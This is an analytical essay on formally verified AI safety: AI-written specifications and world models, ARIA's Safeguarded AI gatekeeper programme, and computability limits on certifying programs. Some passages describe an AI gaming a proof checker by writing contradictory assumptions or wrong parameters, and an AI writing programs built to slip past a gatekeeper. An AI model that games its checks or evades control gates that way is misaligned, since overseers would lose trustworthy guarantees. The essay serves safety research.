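Some harms never reach the monitor. A person who follows bad advice from a chatbot may not come back, and in the records they look the same as a satisfied user who doesn't return. The operator could contact a random sample of users some months later. If 300 people reply and none has come to harm, the rule of thumb used earlier puts the rate of harm below 1% with 95% confidence. That holds only if the people who reply resemble those who don't, and if they can tell that the advice was what harmed them.

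## Having AI write the models, specifications and proofs

Every remedy so far, from model sets to run-time monitors, needs people who can write world models, specifications and proofs, and such people are scarce. The work is slow even for software. Ammann's May 2026 call for proposals on cybersecurity puts the CompCert compiler at about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years, and the seL4 microkernel took several times as much work. A formal model of a hospital would be much larger, and somebody would have to revise it whenever the hospital changed.

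Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want AI to do this work. Language models would read scientific papers, question experts and write the world model as a probabilistic program, one that makes random choices with stated probabilities. They would also turn people's requirements into formal specifications and search for proofs. A small trusted checker would accept or reject each proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI system that found it.

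### Would the help come too late?

The 2024 critics' fourth prediction was that major AI support for formal verification against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all, and that this would be too late. They accepted that AI would probably help with the proofs, but argued that the hard parts are the earlier steps of modelling and specification. Experts had already spent something like millions of hours on these over several decades, and the critics argued that an AI system as good as a human expert would only add more hours of the same kind.

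AI systems short of superintelligence already produce machine-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics. For software, Ammann's call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications in three programming languages. For each specification, off-the-shelf language models had to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

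The prediction has held up better for world models. The supply of expert hours is no longer much of an obstacle, since a thousand AI agents working round the clock put in almost nine million hours a year. But while a proof requires only reasoning, a model of how a drug affects the liver also requires measurements. If a liver injury takes three years to appear, adding more agents won't make it observable any sooner. AI can still choose better experiments and interpret the results faster, which will probably shorten the work a good deal but won't remove the wait.

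Whether AI help comes "too late" also depends on what attackers can do in the meantime. According to the same call, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a vulnerability that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. So for software, the critics were wrong that useful help would have to wait for superintelligence, but AI that attackers could use to find vulnerabilities has arrived at the same time.

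### What a proof checker lets through

Suppose engineers ask an AI system to prove that the vehicle on the track never crosses the line, and they let it write the world model too. It could set the braking strength to 80 instead of 8. It could also write two contradictory assumptions, for example that the vehicle always moves faster than 10 metres per second and always slower than 5. No vehicle satisfies both, so the AI could prove that every vehicle satisfying them stays behind the line, and also that every such vehicle crosses it. A proof checker would correctly accept both proofs.

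This doesn't require any intention to deceive. If developers reward a system for each proof that the checker accepts, training will favour whatever makes proofs easy. David Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because the system must prove its program correct in all cases. This is an advantage when people have fixed the specification beforehand, but when the system also writes the specification, training will favour specifications that make proofs easy.

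Ammann accepts that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that show human reviewers the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in those specs and assumptions. Reviewers will need these tools because an AI system could write a thousand pages of world model in an afternoon, and a single wrong number can make the guarantee worthless.

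More computing power doesn't fix a missing specification either. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) distinguish closed-world tasks, where someone has already settled how to check an answer, from open-world tasks, where building the checker is part of the job. Their example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." An agent won't learn from searching more flights whether it may buy a more expensive ticket without asking, or which version of the company's travel policy applies. They predict that settling such questions will help more than extra search on tasks like this one. They propose benchmarks to test this but haven't run the experiment.

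### Checking a specification against what people meant

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys attempts to have AI turn informal requests into specifications that a machine can check. Even tiny requests can be ambiguous. Someone who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may want [1, 2, 3, 4], or [1, 3, 4] with the repeated number removed entirely. Only the person who asked can say which is right, which is why Lahiri calls validating specifications the central bottleneck.

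People can usually say what the right answer is in a particular case, which lets them test a specification before anyone writes the program. The specification should allow the right answers (Lahiri calls this soundness) and exclude wrong ones (completeness). To measure completeness, one alters a right answer in various ways and counts how many of the altered answers the specification excludes.

One of Lahiri's examples is a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The table applies the specification to the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4.

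| Result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (right) | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2, 3, 4 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2, 2, 3 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2 | Allowed | Excluded |
| Nothing | Allowed | Excluded |

The first specification allows results that leave out elements the two lists share, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, with a valid proof. The corrected version also requires the result to contain every element that is in both lists. Across the evaluation, automated tests of this kind found three specifications that the human reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

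A tool called TiCoder uses the same idea to question the user. It has a language model write several candidate programs, finds an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether one of the outputs is right. Each answer eliminates some candidates. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

Other results in the survey vary with how much people had already written down. Language models wrote conditions that caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. A system called 3DGen did better in a narrower domain. It translated the published standards for 20 network data formats into a specialised language, from which a compiler generates provably correct code for reading those formats. Somebody still has to check that the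 AI system translated the standards correctly, but they have a written text to check against.

These methods depend on people recognising a right answer when they see one. People can easily check which numbers two short lists share, but they can't tell by looking whether a certain dose will injure a certain patient. The questions could still help settle what people mean by harm, for instance by asking whether a week of nausea counts. But a tool like TiCoder asks only about cases where its candidates disagree, so no question will mention the child who runs onto the track if every candidate specification for the vehicle leaves that child out.

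### World models written as code

Language models can write world models as well as specifications. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec et al., 2026) describes a system in which a person lists the state variables, the possible actions, the rules in plain language, and some invariants. A language model then writes a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action. The system accepts the program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test states without breaking an invariant. A second language model can also compare the program with the rules.

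They tested this on three small simulated worlds: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard, and a triage queue in which waiting patients deteriorate. They had written a correct program for each world by hand for comparison. The accepted programs reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted each next state directly completed none of the 24 without a mistake. A small neural network trained on 10,000 steps gave wrong answers to every question about states far outside its training data.

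The direct predictor's errors compound with each step, as in the earlier formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, but a program that encodes the right rule applies it correctly every time.

"Verified" means much less here than it did for seL4. The system checks invariants only on test states and doesn't prove that they hold in every state, so it would rank fairly low on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers. A program can also satisfy the invariants and still be wrong. The invariants for the triage queue might be that no queue has a negative length and that no patient disappears. A program in which patients deteriorate after six hours instead of two would satisfy both. Each check raised accuracy on test questions by 24 percentage points compared with accepting programs unchecked. But when a weak language model wrote the programs, every one of them passed and none followed the rules in all cases.

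Schwoebel and colleagues say the method is for domains that people can describe in symbols, such as inventories, schedules, negotiations and physics with known equations. They warn that a world whose rules are subtly wrong becomes a "confidently-wrong teacher" for any AI system that trains on it. They measured how much this can matter using puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms lists of numbers. A language model trained on 128 such rules solved 40% of puzzles with new rules, while one trained on the same puzzles with corrupted answers solved 6%.

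AI can now take over much of the programming. It can turn the claim "patients deteriorate after two hours" into reliable code in minutes, but someone still has to find out whether the claim is true.

### ARIA's programme changes course

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. Ammann's predecessor, David Dalrymple, set out the original plan in 2024. Its centrepiece was a "gatekeeper", a process that would let an AI system operate only after a proof that it was safe for the task:

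1. Language models consult scientists, papers and data, and propose changes to a shared mathematical model of the setting. Others draft the safety specification from people's deliberations about risks and benefits. Human experts audit every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
2. A training process adapts a powerful AI system to the task and at the same time makes it easier to verify.
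3. Another AI system searches for a proof that, for every starting condition in a stated range, the chance of an unsafe outcome is below a limit.
4. If a formally verified checker accepts the proof, the system goes into service.

Dalrymple wanted to show this working in at least one narrow domain worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains or designing clinical trials. One sample specification required the chance of the system harming anyone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing to be below one in 10,000. The larger hope was that rival developers might all agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers, if gatekeepers could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

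In November 2025, ARIA stopped the programme's planned £18 million of spending on machine learning. Dalrymple said in an interview with the agency that every recent frontier model had been more capable than expected, so AI would probably develop the skills this money was meant to fund without it. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant. The money went instead to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models, which any AI system could use.

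Ammann's programme then dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chatbot. By then, companies had made high-risk AI openly available, despite the hope in the original plan that they might not. Ammann wrote in a May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

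Cybersecurity suits formal methods because software has a nearly ready-made world model. Ammann's £20 million call covers only "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to running code. This excludes phishing, badly configured systems, supply-chain tampering and physical side channels. Pure cyber attacks account for an estimated 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, gives an independent team one week to try to break it, and spends the last week reviewing the results. The attacks test what a proof takes for granted, since the specification may be incomplete or the list of threats may omit a real one.

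That division of labour is sensible but harder to copy in other domains. A team of attackers can try thousands of inputs on a firewall in a week and reset it after each one, which nobody can do with patients.

The programme is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first were due to start in September 2026, so there has been little time for results, and the programme ends in late 2027. Its other work has produced theory and groundwork. Ammann's programme lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active in August 2026, including ones led by Abate, Capucci and Myers; Kosoy's has closed. In the application closest to the original plan, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and picked out promising uses.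 It is now working with companies to build and test them, but it does not yet have an AI system running a supply chain under a guarantee.

ARIA says it changed course because AI is progressing quickly and cyberattacks are an urgent problem, and Ammann still intends to move on to hardware, energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. So the change isn't evidence that AI can't model physical systems, but it does mean that the original question of whether a gatekeeper can work where the world model is hard to build remains largely untested.

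### Consistency instead of correctness

The new thesis has a more modest aim for science. Ammann wants AI to make complex models in fields such as epidemiology, climate science and macroeconomics more formal and easier to audit. She notes that the evidence in these fields is mixed and the causes are uncertain, which may mean "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency".

Suppose one team's epidemic model assumes that each case stays infectious for ten days and infects 0.2 people a day, so each case leads to two more and the epidemic grows. Another team's model of hospital demand assumes that people are infectious for five days. At the same daily rate, each case would lead to only one more, and the epidemic would stay level. If a government joined the two models to plan hospital beds, the result would be meaningless, and in a model with thousands of assumptions nobody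 might notice. A consistency check would find the conflict, though it wouldn't show which figure is wrong.

Consistency also protects against empty proofs, since any claim can be proved from assumptions that contradict each other. One worked example that satisfies every assumption at once, such as a single simulated epidemic, is enough to show that the assumptions are consistent.

A consistent model can still be false. Suppose immunity lasts a year in one model and for life in another. Both can be free of contradictions and fit the first winter's data, yet they predict very different second winters, so at most one is right. Checking a model against new data as they arrive helps, but a vague enough model passes that test too.

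A consistency guarantee would therefore let a minister rely on the claim that a forecast follows from its assumptions, and see how the forecast changes if an assumption does. If several rival models all predict that a policy is safe, the guarantee covers that set of models, without any claim that the set contains the truth. Models with such guarantees would be an improvement on most that governments use now, which few outsiders can audit. The guarantees wouldn't justify letting an AI system act on the forecast unsupervised, because a bound on the risk to actual people requires a model that covers what can actually happen.

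### Programs that no rulebook can certify

Some researchers argue that the whole project faces a mathematical limit, even for software. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. A program must never perform one forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. For each decision, the gatekeeper needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

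No gatekeeper can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and does something unsafe only if it finishes. That program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A gatekeeper that certified all the safe programs and no others could therefore identify every computation that runs forever, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no method can do this.

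The argument applies to simple programs too. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Testing it for a million steps finds nothing wrong, but the program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared.

For other rules the position is worse, as the table shows.

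| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every safe program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes, by watching it happen | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

A time limit makes all of these questions answerable, but for some programs, answering correctly takes the gatekeeper about as long as running them up to the limit would. These programs run the gatekeeper's method on themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

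The reply is that a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program. It needs a checkable list that includes the programs people need and excludes everything forbidden, and it can reject everything not on the list, including some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that this is possible whenever such a list exists, and points to systems that already work this way. Linux, for example, runs certain extensions in its kernel only if a verifier can establish that they are safe. In *proof-carrying code*, whoever writes the program has to supply a proof that it is safe.

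How much this matters depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle checked all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and sound methods settled whether the program was safe for 98.2% of them. For the rule about secrets, they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. In a separate sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, watching the first 128 steps caught every unsafe one. The hard cases are mostly programs that somebody designed to be hard. An AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper might well write such programs, but that wouldn't help it under proof-carrying code, because a program without a proof doesn't run.

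In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to general AI that can rewrite itself. No algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. A second AI system supervising the first would need certifying too, and so would its own supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour, and are therefore narrow.

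That conclusion goes further than the theorems do. They rule out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but engineers can choose which system to build. Suppose a system can install a new version of itself only if a checker that no version can alter accepts a proof that the new version is safe and will follow the same rule. If the first version is safe, every later version is too, which makes safety an invariant. The system can keep changing, but it has to give up any improvement that it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably calls such measures sacrifices, but the theorems don't show how large the sacrifice has to be. Dalrymple planned in 2024 to reduce it by training AI systems to be easy to verify from the start.

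In medicine or economics, the first difficulty is modelling how harm occurs. Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a specified event that a machine can recognise when it happens, and the paper states that it isn't a model of harm. Even a gatekeeper that could answer every question about a drug-design program's code would need a model of what the molecules do in the body.
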